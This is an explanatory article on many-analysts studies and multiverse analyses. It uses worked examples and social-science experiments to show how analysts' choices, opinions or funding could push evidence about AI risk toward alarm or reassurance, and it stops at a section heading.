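# Many-analysts and multiverse reanalysis of evidence about AI risk

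## How one dataset can support alarm or reassurance

Evidence about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) comes increasingly from data, such as tests of whether a chatbot helps beginners through laboratory work and measurements of how long a task an AI system can finish on its own. Researchers analysing the results must decide whom to count, what to measure and which statistical test to run. Two competent researchers can make different choices, each for good reasons, and reach different conclusions from the same data. Many-analysts studies and multiverse analyses are two methods for finding out how much the conclusions vary. Social scientists did much of the early work on both methods, on questions unrelated to AI.

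Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 specialists in uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task. Policymakers and developers increasingly rely on such studies when making decisions, yet the published versions often omit details of method, in some cases for safety reasons. A reader usually sees one number and cannot tell what other numbers the same data would have yielded under different analyses.

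If analysts' choices can change a result, a group's choices can also have a lean, a systematic tendency to push results toward alarm (higher risk from AI) or reassurance (lower risk). Many people suspect that a group's lean follows its financial interests. Researchers can test this without first settling how dangerous AI is.

### A trial with three answers

In a hypothetical uplift trial, the organisers recruit 800 people with no laboratory training and randomly assign 400 to use an AI model and the internet, and 400 to use the internet alone. After eight weeks, 120 people in the AI group and 108 in the internet group have completed a difficult procedure. But 100 people in the AI group and 40 in the internet group dropped out without finishing it, and the analyst has to decide how to handle them in the analysis.

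| Treatment of the drop-outs | AI group | Internet group | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them all as failures | 120 of 400 (30%) | 108 of 400 (27%) | 3 points |
| Leave them out | 120 of 300 (40%) | 108 of 360 (30%) | 10 points |
| Assume that 30% of them would have succeeded | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 7.5 points |

If drop-outs count as failures, a gap this wide would appear by chance about one time in three even if the model were useless. If they are excluded, it would appear less than one time in a hundred, and the headline could be that AI raises beginners' success by a third.

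Each way of handling drop-outs has a justification. Counting them as failures keeps the two groups as they were randomly assigned. Leaving them out better represents the person a security official worries about, who would not give up in week three, but it can exaggerate the model's effect. If the weakest people in the AI group were the ones who left, the rest would look better even if the model hadn't helped them. Filling in a 30% success rate for drop-outs avoids both problems but relies on a guess.

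One complete set of choices like these (sample, outcome, statistical model, test) is a specification, and the quantity it is supposed to estimate is the estimand. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article addressed to sociologists, urges researchers to define the estimand precisely, in terms that don't depend on any statistical model. The *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from ICH, the international council that harmonises rules for drug trials, distinguishes people who stop taking the treatment from people who leave the study. In the invented trial, a participant who stops using the chatbot but keeps coming to the laboratory still has an outcome, so the researchers must decide whether their question includes people like that. When a participant leaves the study, the outcome is missing and the analyst has to deal with the gap in the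 data. The 3-point and 10-point figures are therefore arguably estimates of different quantities (the effect on everyone offered the model, and the effect on those who kept using it), whereas the 3-point and 7.5-point figures are estimates of the same quantity under different guesses about the people who left.

One uplift researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies conflate how well people use AI for a task today with how well they would use it after a few more years of practice with a released model.

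*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a real trial similar to the invented one. It randomised 153 novices to work with large language models or with the internet alone on tasks that together model the making of a virus. The main result was null, with 5.2% of the model group and 6.6% of the internet group completing the core sequence. On one task, growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. The one-sided P value was 0.059, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. That analysis counts the 25 people who left early or attended too few sessions as failures. Among the 128 regular attenders, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and P fell to 0.025. The two groups lost almost equal numbers, 13 and 12, so uneven drop-out cannot explain the shift as it could in the invented trial.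 The paper reports both analyses, and either would have been acceptable on its own.

### How honest analysts end up in different places

The statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explained why none of this requires cheating. A researcher may run a single test but choose it after seeing the data, and would have chosen another, equally sensible test had the data come out differently. They think this is far more common than fixing the test in advance or trying dozens and publishing the best. They write the test as *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), where *y* is the data and φ(*y*) is the analyst's choices, which depend on the data. A P value assumes that the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data, so in such cases it overstates the evidence.

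Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether the problems concern health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, as would an effect only among women. A researcher who found either could explain it plausibly without having searched through many comparisons for a significant result.

An analyst's expectations could bias the result in the same way. An analyst who expects chatbots to be harmless sees a 10-point uplift, looks for what might have gone wrong, notices the drop-outs and adds them back as failures. One who expects danger sees a 3-point uplift, looks for what might be masking the effect and excludes the drop-outs. Each stops looking when the answer seems right, and each can defend the chosen specification in good faith.

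### Many analysts and many analyses

In a many-analysts study, independent teams receive the same data and the same question, and each reports its own answer. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, describe the best-known case, in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. The margin of error in each analysis accounts only for sampling variation, so someone who read just one could not tell how much the results varied between analysts.

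A multiverse analysis needs only one team, which runs every combination of choices it considers reasonable on one dataset and reports all the results, often as a specification curve that orders them by size and shows the choices behind each. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, point out that even a preregistered study, in which researchers commit to a plan beforehand, follows one path and doesn't show readers what other choices would have found. Other choices can give alarming results. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reran one software study under 3,072 combinations of choices. Six reproduced all four of the original findings, and in about a third at least one finding could be reversed. A multiverse analysis can also support the original result. When Linde and colleagues put a study of news coverage of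 China through 144 combinations, every estimate kept the original's positive sign, although some were too uncertain to rule out zero.

A multiverse analysis shows how much an analyst's lean could change the result, but it includes specifications that no analyst would have picked. Testing whether funding influences analysts' choices requires a many-analysts study, because only that shows which specifications they pick.

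### Why nobody needs to know the true risk

The obvious test of a biased team is to compare its answer with the correct one. For AI risk nobody has the correct one.

Comparing published papers by funder seems to be the next best approach, and medicine has many such comparisons. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a review of nutrition science in which studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely as those without industry money to report a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion. But those studies had different subjects and different data, and a sponsor can choose to fund questions that will probably produce favourable results, so the figure doesn't separate the effect of choosing the question from the effect of how the data were handled.

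Giving everyone the same dataset separates them. Write a team's estimate as the sum of four parts:

$$y_{ig} = \theta + s + \lambda_g + \varepsilon_{ig}$$

Here *y* is the estimate from team *i* in group *g*; θ is the truth; *s* is the error that all teams share because they share the data; λ is the lean of the team's group; and ε is noise specific to that team. The shared error can be large. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reported that a growing number of developers would not take part in a trial of how much AI speeds up programmers because they did not want to work without AI. Their absence probably pushed the estimated speed-up down. Those developers left no records, so every team that analysed the data would start from the same distorted sample.

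Now average the estimates within group A and within group B, and subtract:

$$\bar{y}_A - \bar{y}_B = (\lambda_A - \lambda_B) + (\bar{\varepsilon}_A - \bar{\varepsilon}_B)$$

Both averages include the truth and the shared error, so subtracting one average from the other cancels them. The result is the difference between the two leans, plus any noise that has not averaged out.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI access truly raises success by 6 points and that a recruitment flaw lowers the measured effect by 2 points. Three company-funded teams (C) lean 1 point toward reassurance, and three philanthropy-funded teams (P) lean 3 points toward alarm.

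| Team | Truth | Shared error | Lean | Noise | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 6 | −2 | −1 | +2 | 5 |
| C2 | 6 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| C3 | 6 | −2 | −1 | +3 | 6 |
| P1 | 6 | −2 | +3 | −1 | 6 |
| P2 | 6 | −2 | +3 | +2 | 9 |
| P3 | 6 | −2 | +3 | −1 | 6 |

An observer sees only the last column, where the company teams' estimates average 4 points and the philanthropy teams' average 7, a difference of 3. The two groups' leans differ by 4 points, but noise reduced the observed difference by 1. If the true value were 20 points instead of 6, every estimate would rise by 14 and the difference would still be 3.

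Noise does not cancel out when two sides are compared, and there may be a great deal of it. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on AI agents as data analysts, notes that in one large many-analysts study of immigration and social policy, the factors the researchers identified explained 2.6% of the variance in results, while 95.2% remained unexplained. Using more teams reduces the effect of noise. If noise typically moves an estimate by 2.5 points, the uncertainty (standard error) in the difference between the sides is about 2 points with three teams on each side and half a point with fifty.

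The subtraction works only if θ means the same thing for every analyst. Bertran and colleagues therefore gave all their analysts the same estimand, because analysts who estimate different quantities can appear to disagree when they do not. But fixing the estimand also keeps the comparison from capturing one of the likelier ways for a lean to operate. In the drop-out example, much of the room for a lean lay in the choice between the effect on everyone and the effect on those who persist. Even at its best, the comparison measures only the difference between the groups, so it cannot detect a lean they share or show which group is closer to the truth.

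### Deciding what counts as alarming

Before the organisers can interpret these calculations as alarming or reassuring, they have to decide which direction counts as more risk. The simplest rule gives each dataset a sign, so that a larger number always means more risk. For a trial of AI help with virology, greater uplift is plainly the alarming direction. Other cases are harder. If a trial finds that programmers work more slowly with AI tools while believing that they work faster, the result is a little reassuring to anyone who fears that AI will soon speed up its own development, but worrying to anyone who fears that people trust AI too readily. Similarly, an AI system that finds software flaws quickly helps both attackers and defenders.

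The organisers must specify both the risk and the direction before they see results. Someone who codes the results afterwards, knowing which teams reported what, makes analytic choices of their own and can turn almost any difference into the expected one. Recording whether a team found the hypothesis "supported" does not help either. For example, Bertran and colleagues asked whether AI assistance increases the time programmers need. A "yes" means that the AI slowed programmers down, which on most accounts of runaway AI progress is the reassuring answer.

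The organisers need to code the wording of a conclusion separately from its numbers. Hong and colleagues concluded that the models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit, and a press officer could lead with either half. The organisers also need a cut-off between reassuring and alarming results. If they agree beforehand that an uplift under 5 points is reassuring, the invented trial's result is reassuring when drop-outs are counted as failures and alarming under the other two ways of treating them. With a cut-off of 2 points, all three results would be alarming.

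### Who pays, and what people suspect

Money for research on AI risk comes mainly from AI companies, philanthropies and governments, and one fund can combine all three. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a fund called the Alignment Project, which has awarded its first 60 grants and raised £27 million in all. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences backed the fund from its launch. A team with an Alignment Project grant therefore has more than one kind of funder, which makes it hard to group teams by funder.

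Some philanthropic funding for AI work explicitly aims to reduce catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, invited projects that help mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI and offered typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. The new Transformative AI Fund at EA Funds, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, focuses primarily on reducing global catastrophic risks.

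More has been written about the suspicion of company money. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) observes that technology companies generate and control the data scientists need and also fund much of the science. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) draws a parallel with tobacco, because an industry that faces regulation gains by denying risks and delaying action. Several of the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour or neutrality of industry research. These concerns would lead us to expect industry research to lean toward reassurance. But a company also sells its models, and a finding that its latest one can do frightening things is a kind of advertisement. That would lead us to expect hype, which would appear as alarm in a company's analysis of capabilities data.

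Funding from safety philanthropy raises the opposite suspicion, that it favors alarming results. A fund that exists to reduce catastrophic risk has less to do if the risk turns out to be small, and so do its grantees, who may hope for another grant. But such a fund also has good reason to learn which risks are small, so that it can spend elsewhere. Even without pressure from anyone, the research it funds could lean toward alarm because the people who apply for grants already worry about AI.

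The suspicion that company funding biases analysts is hard to test because the bias could run in either direction. Suppose company-funded teams lean 2 points toward alarm on datasets about what models can do and 2 points toward reassurance on datasets about the harm models cause. A study that pooled equal numbers of each would show an average lean of zero and miss both biases.

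## Experiments that gave many teams the same data

A difference between company-funded and philanthropy-funded analysts means little until someone has measured how much analysts differ for other reasons. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience, finance and economics have measured this variation, mostly since 2018, by giving the same dataset to dozens of teams with no obvious stake in the answer. The teams disagreed a good deal, and researchers still dispute what the disagreement means. Some think it reflects a source of uncertainty that ordinary margins of error leave out, while others think the organisers asked vague questions and accepted poor analyses.

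### Red cards, brain scans, immigration and futures

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), who ran the red-card study, recruited 61 researchers through an open call, from bachelor's students to full professors. The 29 teams received records of 2,034 footballers, covering every referee each player had met in his career, with ratings of the players' skin tone from photographs. The teams commented on one another's methods before finishing their analyses. The median estimate was that players with the darkest skin had 31% higher odds of a red card than players with the lightest. Estimates ranged from about 10% lower odds to nearly three times the odds. Silberzahn and colleagues found that neither the type of statistical model nor the number of control variables explained much of the spread.

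Brain imaging gives analysts even more choices, because they must align, smooth and filter the scans before they can test anything. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams used the same workflow. Some teams reached different conclusions about a hypothesis even though their intermediate maps of brain activity were similar, so part of the disagreement arose late in the analysis, when teams used their maps to decide yes or no on the hypothesis.

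Breznau, Gruber, Sand and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, tested the claim that more immigration reduces public support for social policies. This is the study, mentioned earlier, in which about 95% of the variance in results remained unexplained. Breznau and colleagues gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same survey data from many countries, and the estimates ran from large negative effects to large positive ones. In 54 of their 89 conclusions the teams rejected the hypothesis, in 23 they supported it, and in 12 they said that the data could not test it. (Whether the researchers' own views on immigration affected their results has become a dispute of its own.)

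Most of that variation was within teams. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, attribute 11.2% of the total variance to differences between teams, which leaves about 89% to differences among the models each team ran. A team that runs several models can choose which one to report as its headline result, and its lean could affect that result through this choice alone.

The finance experiment had the most teams. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2021) gave 164 of them one sample and six hypotheses. According to CXO Advisory, an investment-research site, the sample held 720 million trades in futures on the EuroStoxx 50 share index over 17 years. Each hypothesis concerned a trend, such as a change in how efficient the market was, and the teams had to devise their own measure of it before computing the average yearly change. Menkveld and colleagues named the spread between teams the nonstandard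 error (NSE), to set it beside the standard error (SE), which measures the uncertainty that comes from having a limited sample. The two turned out to be about equal. If they are also independent, the total uncertainty is

$$\sqrt{SE^2 + NSE^2} \approx \sqrt{2}\,SE \approx 1.4\,SE$$

so a margin of error that covers sampling alone ought to be about 40% wider. The participants themselves underestimated how much they would disagree.

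### A hundred studies chosen at random

The organisers of these experiments picked their own questions, and may have picked ones on which analysts were bound to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026) reduced that risk by starting from a random sample. An earlier project, SCORE, had drawn 600 articles published between 2009 and 2018 from 62 journals in economics, psychology, political science, education, criminology and other fields. Aczel and colleagues went through these until they had 100 with usable data. They left out any article whose original result SCORE had tried and failed to reproduce, so the disagreements they found do not come from original results that nobody could recompute. For each study they chose one claim that an effect exists in a stated direction.

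At least five researchers then analysed each dataset, each working alone. The 457 participants produced 504 reanalyses, for $100 each and co-authorship. They could read the original article, because the organisers feared that hiding its method would also obscure what its authors had meant by the claim. Each reanalyst could first run as many analyses as they liked, and had to report whether the data supported the claim. They then had to produce a single statistical result to compare with the one in the article, following a few instructions on matters such as which observations to exclude.

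Those single results came from many kinds of test, so Aczel and colleagues converted them, where they could, to Cohen's *d*, which expresses an effect in standard deviations. A *d* of 0.5 means that the averages of two groups differ by half a standard deviation. They had decided in advance to count two results as the same if their *d*s differed by no more than 0.05. By that rule, 34% of the 396 usable reanalyses matched the original, and every reanalysis matched in only 5 of 95 studies. With a tolerance of 0.20, 57% of reanalyses matched, and all of them matched in 23% of studies.

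In the invented uplift trial, the 3-point uplift (with drop-outs counted as failures) corresponds to a *d* of about 0.08 by the usual conversion from odds, and the 10-point uplift (with drop-outs excluded) corresponds to about 0.24. These results differ by 0.16, so they disagree under the narrow rule but agree under the wide one. The 57% therefore includes pairs of results that would produce very different headlines about AI.

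Analysts agreed more often on the conclusion than on the size of the effect. In the first task, 74% of reanalysts reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24% found no effect or could not tell, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. The 24% matters for AI risk because a finding of no effect is often the reassuring answer there.

Every reanalyst agreed with the original conclusion in only 34 of the 100 studies (the match with the other 34% figure is a coincidence). More than 80% agreed in 39 studies, and more than half agreed in 80. If each reanalyst had an independent 74% chance of agreeing, all five would agree in about 22 studies out of 100. The actual number was higher because disagreements were concentrated in some studies. Some claims held up under almost any reasonable analysis, while others depended on the analysis chosen, and readers could not have distinguished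 them from the original article alone.

The share of results that matched within the 0.05 tolerance differed little by field, at 39% in psychology, 33% in political science and 29% in economics. Study design mattered more, according to figures from Aczel and colleagues.

| Measure of agreement | All | Experiments | Observational studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalyses within 0.05 *d* of the original | 34% | 44% | 28% |
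| Reanalyses with the same conclusion | 74% | 82% | 69% |
| Studies in which every reanalyst agreed | 34% | 47% | 27% |

Experimenters control how they generate their data and usually have fewer variables to handle, which may leave analysts with fewer choices. Uplift trials are experiments, so the middle column is the better guide to them. Data on changes in AI systems' abilities over the years are closer to observational data.

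The reanalysts also tended to find smaller effects. The original results had a mean *d* of 0.73 and a median of 0.43, while the reanalyses had a mean of 0.49 and a median of 0.35. Because both groups used the same data, the true effect and any shared error largely cancel when their results are compared, as they would in a comparison between funders. The difference is the closest these experiments come to measuring a lean. Aczel and colleagues think the original authors may have leaned toward large effects, or the reanalysts toward small ones, or both.

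Some of the gap could also come from how the organisers chose the claims. They chose claims supported by a statistically significant test in the article, and some of those tests were probably significant because the original researchers had happened on a favourable specification. New analysts would then find smaller effects on average, even if they had no bias. A study of AI evidence that started from striking published results would have the same problem, and its organisers could mistake this expected drop in effect size for a bias toward reassuring conclusions.

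Five reanalyses per study cannot show the full range of defensible answers. Aczel and colleagues judged that they could recruit at most 500 analysts, a limit that would not apply to AI analysts. The reanalysts were also not wholly independent. The original article may have drawn them toward its method, although some may have wanted to report something new.

### The objection that the questions were vague

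The sociologists Auspurg and Brüderl read the 29 red-card teams' reports and concluded that the teams had answered at least four different questions. Some teams took the task literally and compared how often dark-skinned and light-skinned players received red cards, with no adjustment. Most asked whether referees discriminate, which means comparing players who are alike in position, age and so on. Others looked for the set of variables that best predicts red cards and checked whether skin tone was among them. A few tried unorthodox methods because they thought a crowd project called for variety. A control variable that is right for one of these analyses can be wrong for another, so the answers were bound to differ.

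Auspurg and Brüderl then restricted the question to discrimination and ran a multiverse analysis with 486 combinations of control variables and ways of entering them. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the 29 teams' 1.31. The standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the teams, though two extreme estimates account for some of the teams' spread. Every combination gave darker-skinned players higher odds of a red card, and 68% of the results were statistically significant.

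Two people decided which choices were reasonable in that analysis, and two people will usually allow less variety than 29 teams. Still, two other results suggest that the narrow range is real. An independent multiverse analysis by Young and Stewart allowed more variety and gave a similar distribution. Among the ten red-card teams that had clearly asked about discrimination, the standard deviation was 0.10. The second result seems to be stronger evidence because those analysts made their own choices.

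Auspurg and Brüderl doubted that the shared answer was right, despite the agreement. The dataset did not record each player's minutes on the field or how often he committed fouls, and they calculated that a modest link between such a variable and both skin tone and red cards would make the effect statistically insignificant. They thought it likely that better data would show no racial bias. In the previous section's sum, a clear question reduced the noise but not the shared error.

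Engzell made a similar objection to the immigration study in a letter to the journal. He expected more careful hypotheses, measurement and causal reasoning to remove most of the spread. Breznau and Rinke welcomed the advice but replied that they had meant to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which a researcher has a hypothesis and some data that look suitable for testing it. The spread also persisted after they adjusted for the observable parts of the teams' models, including which of up to eight measures from the data a team had used. They admitted that nobody yet had the evidence to say how much a sharper question would help.

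The reply is somewhat persuasive for AI risk, where people do ask vague questions. "Does this model help novices make a pathogen?" doesn't specify which novices, how much practice they have had or what they would use instead. If analysts of an uplift trial disagreed because each had settled those points differently, a policymaker who read only one report would still be relying on one person's choices. The objection is more persuasive against the idea that data analysis is inherently arbitrary, because the red-card reanalysis suggests that much of the disagreement disappears once people agree on what they are estimating.

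Aczel and colleagues required each claim to be worded conceptually rather than statistically, which left the reanalysts to decide how to measure the concepts. They say that ambiguous claims probably added to the spread, but they did not vary the wording to test this.

### One question under three sets of instructions

*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025) reports an experiment designed partly to test this objection. In a smaller 2021 study, Huntington-Klein and colleagues had asked seven economists to redo each of two published analyses, and no two reported the same sample size. In the new study, 146 teams answered the same question three times, under instructions that left them less freedom each time. They estimated how much eligibility for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) changed the chance that a person born in Mexico worked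 full time. DACA is a 2012 US programme that lets some undocumented immigrants who arrived as children work legally.

In the first round, the teams downloaded data from a large annual US survey and chose their own research design. In the second, the organisers specified exactly whom to count as eligible and whom to compare them with, and told the teams to compare how the two groups' employment had changed. In the third, the organisers kept those instructions and supplied data they had already cleaned. In the table below, the "middle half" runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and in the rows on estimates, more precise estimates count for more.

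| | Round 1: free choice | Round 2: groups defined | Round 3: data prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate (percentage points) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Width of the middle half of estimates (percentage points) | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Width of the middle half of sample sizes (people) | 295,187 | 29,144 | about 0 |
| Share of estimates statistically significant | 78% | 60% | 64% |

Defining the groups brought the sample sizes much closer together, but the estimates became more spread out. Huntington-Klein and Portner attributed this largely to teams that had not followed the definition exactly. They put the share of exact matches at 20–25% in their text, but the counts in one of their tables come to 47 of 145. A mismatch could be as small as including people who arrived at age 16 when the rule said under 16. The estimates formed two clusters because teams that matched the definition tended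 to report the larger effects that became typical in round 3, while the others stayed near the round 1 results.

A defender of the vague-question objection can fairly reply that the round 1 question was never very vague, since it already named the policy, the population, the outcome and the years. Most of the round 1 estimates were also fairly close together, with the middle half running from 1.2 to 4.3 points. Almost any economist with an estimate in that range would have said that DACA modestly raised full-time work. The organisers also mistakenly left an eligibility rule about schooling or military service out of the round 1 instructions, so the first two rounds differ in more than how precise the question was.

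Giving the teams prepared data did the most to bring their estimates together, although the fall in variance was not statistically significant. It also nearly doubled the median estimate compared with round 1. Teams in round 3 could no longer depart from the organisers' definition of the groups, whether by mistake or for good reasons. Whoever cleans a dataset can therefore strongly influence the result, and comparing groups of teams cannot reveal that influence because they all share the cleaned data. If an AI company cleaned the data from its own uplift trial and then invited outside analysts to study it, their agreement would be little evidence about whether the cleaning was biased.

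The teams also used 333 different sets of control variables in 435 submissions, but the choice of variables had little effect on the estimates. How a team entered a variable such as age into its model made more difference. Each researcher's estimates were only weakly correlated from one round to the next, at about 0.2 between the first two rounds and 0.08 between the second and third. If some economists consistently found large effects, these correlations should have been higher. This is only weak evidence against personal leanings, because the instructions changed between rounds and few people have strong feelings about this particular estimate.

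### Mistakes, expertise and peer review

The other half of the objection is that some of the analyses were bad, and several of the DACA estimates certainly look that way. One team in round 1 reported that the programme raised full-time work by 66 percentage points, and one in round 3, using data that the organisers had already cleaned, reported a fall of 81 points. Outliers like these kept the unweighted standard deviation of the estimates at about 10 points in all three rounds, but the middle half of the estimates excludes them.

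Even so, the evidence that better analysts agree more is mixed. In the hundred-study project, reanalysts who rated their own statistical skills highly matched the original results about as often as the rest, though nearly all reanalysts rated themselves highly. Aczel and colleagues also had other researchers evaluate the reanalyses. In the subset where the evaluators agreed, 73% of the analyses they rated as high quality reached the original conclusion, against 84% of those they rated as medium. The medium group had only 25 analyses, so the difference may be noise, but it doesn't support the idea that weak analysts caused the disagreement.

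In the 2021 working paper on the finance study, Menkveld and colleagues reported that the spread varied only weakly with the merits of the team, the reproducibility of its work or its peer ratings. In the journal version, *Nonstandard errors* (2024), they reported that the spread was smaller for more reproducible or higher-rated research. Aczel and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the quality of an analysis plan does not explain the results, while Huntington-Klein and Portner cite it as evidence that better teams agree more. Both interpretations can be right if higher quality reduces the spread only slightly.

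Peer review has a mixed record too. The finance teams submitted short papers, received reviewers' comments and revised, and the spread between them fell significantly. In the DACA study, the organisers randomly assigned two-thirds of the researchers to review one another's work in pairs after each round, and found no effect on the spread. The reviewers there were fellow participants, revision was optional, and most researchers didn't revise. So the two results may differ because reviewers in finance had more influence, or because the finance teams would have corrected some of their work anyway once they returned to it. A reviewer can also reduce the spread by steering every team toward his or her favourite method, without bringing any of them closer to the truth.

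Reviewers of this kind rarely see coding mistakes. The evaluators in the hundred-study project read descriptions of the methods and results but did not check whether the scripts matched the descriptions. Huntington-Klein and Portner did read their teams' code to see how each had selected its sample. A few teams had included non-veterans where the instructions called for veterans, apparently because they had typed a 1 when the survey marks veterans with a 2. Such mistakes add noise to a comparison between funders, but they bias it only if one side's analysts make more of them in the same direction.

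## Whether analysts' views predict their results

Some of the organisers also asked their analysts for their opinions, so researchers can check whether those with different opinions got different results. The closest test so far of the kind of bias that funding might produce concerns immigration policy. Since early 2026, two pairs of researchers using the same data have disagreed about whether the analysts' opinions had any effect.

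### Sorting the teams by opinion

Before the teams in the immigration experiment saw any data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws in their country of residence should be relaxed or made tougher, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (relaxed). The teams then reproduced a published study that had found no effect of immigration on support for social programmes, and extended it as they thought best. In 2022 the organisers concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the variation in results.

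The economist George Borjas later noticed in the public data that analysts' opinions correlated with their estimates. Breznau, one of the organisers, at first suspected a fluke, according to an interview in Dolan (2026), *158 scientists used the same data, but their politics predicted the results*. The two then worked together, and Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reported that opinion had shaped the results after all. Their data cover 158 researchers in 71 teams, slightly fewer than the organisers counted in 2022, and 1,253 statistical models.

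Nearly half of the researchers chose 5 or 6 on the scale, only 7.7% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. Borjas and Breznau called a team pro-immigration if more than half its members chose 5 or 6. Because so few researchers chose 1 or 2, they used a looser rule for anti-immigration teams, which needed only one such member. They counted the two teams that met both conditions as pro-immigration, and the teams that met neither as moderate.

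Each estimate is the change in the probability that a person supports government provision of social programmes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. An estimate of 0.01 means that support rises by one percentage point. The table combines figures from the article and from Borjas and Breznau (2026), *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings*. "Large" means in the bottom or top tenth of all estimates.

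| | Pro-immigration teams | Moderate teams | Anti-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 31 | 31 | 9 |
| Number of models | 575 | 544 | 134 |
| Mean estimate | 0.014 | −0.008 | −0.019 |
| Large, significant negative estimates | 2.8% | 8.6% | 11.9% |
| Large, significant positive estimates | 5.9% | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| Mean rating by peers (standard deviations from average) | −0.33 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

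The mean estimates fall in the order we would expect if teams' views biased their results, but they are close together. The means of the pro- and anti-immigration teams differ by 0.033, about a quarter of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the estimates.

Borjas and Breznau then estimated a regression of the form

$$\text{estimate}_{rs} = \alpha I_r + \text{controls}_r + \text{error}_{rs}$$

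where *r* is the team, *s* is one of its models, *I* is the team's opinion and α is the effect they wanted to measure. The controls were team size, statistical skill, experience with the topic and the members' academic disciplines. They weighted the models so that each team counted equally, however many it had submitted. The gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams grew to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031 and a P value of 0.008. That is as big as the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of the adjusted estimates. If the immigrant share rose by one point, an average pro-immigration team would put public support for social programmes 8.5 points higher than an average anti-immigration team would.

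Even so, all the variables in that regression, including opinion, together explain only about 7% of the variation. Analysts' opinions can shift one group's average substantially and still account for little of the total variation.

### Why the organisers had found nothing

In 2022 the organisers had also included analysts' opinions in a regression, but alongside many variables describing the models, such as the type of regression and whether it adjusted for country and year. Opinion had no significant effect. Borjas and Breznau argue that this analysis could not have detected results leaning towards analysts' opinions, because opinion affects the results through the choice of model, and controlling for that choice leaves little of the effect.

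The uplift trial from the first section shows the problem. Suppose that 100 company-funded teams and 100 philanthropy-funded teams analyse it. Eighty of the company teams count drop-outs as failures and report an uplift of 3 points, while 20 leave them out and report 10. Among the philanthropy teams, 20 count drop-outs as failures and 80 leave them out. The company teams' average is 4.4 points and the philanthropy teams' average is 8.6, a difference of 4.2 points. Among teams that treated drop-outs the same way, the difference disappears, because they all report the same uplift whoever funded them. A regression that controls for the treatment of drop-outs makes this comparison, and an incautious reader would conclude that funding has no effect.

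The argument holds whatever the immigration data show. A test of whether funders influence results has to leave the analytic choices out of the main comparison. Controlling for them instead tests whether opinion or funding affects results through something other than the recorded choices, such as coding mistakes.

### Five choices and the ratings

To find the route, Borjas and Breznau looked through 103 recorded decisions and settled on five:

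- whether to combine attitudes to jobs, health, housing and so on into one score;
- whether to measure immigration as the foreign-born share of the population or as the yearly net inflow;
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years;
- whether to include every available country;
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. For each combination, Borjas and Breznau averaged all the estimates that teams had obtained with it, then compared these averages for the combinations that pro- and anti-immigration teams chose. The gap between the two groups was 0.058, which is 68% of the full gap of 0.085. When Borjas and Breznau measured opinion by the share of each team's members on either side, the figure was 54%.

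No single choice clearly separates the two groups. For example, 25% of the pro-immigration teams' models and 24% of the anti-immigration teams' models included every country. The argument therefore depends on combinations of choices, and is partly circular. Borjas and Breznau report that only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest expected estimates, but those expected estimates come entirely from the same teams' results. If the teams got low estimates for some other reason, the calculation would still attribute them to the five choices. Running all 58 combinations on the survey data, with everything else held fixed, would be a better test.

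Nobody recorded which models the teams tried and abandoned, so the data cannot show whether any team deliberately chose models to get the answer it preferred. Borjas and Breznau suggest a benign explanation, that researchers with limited time stop trying new models once they find an appealing result.

Borjas and Breznau also used ratings from the original experiment, in which four or five fellow participants scored each description of a planned model from 1 to 7 without knowing who had written it or what result it would produce. Moderate teams scored highest and pro-immigration teams lowest, and the differences remained after adjusting for skill, experience and discipline. Borjas and Breznau read this as a sign that strong opinions lower the quality of research. They concede that the raters may have preferred ordinary models, which tended to reproduce the null result everyone had started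 from, and that an unusual model could be closer to the truth. Their supplement gives this second explanation some support, since the pro-immigration teams had the most statistical experience and more experienced teams generally received lower ratings.

### Four teams with categories of their own

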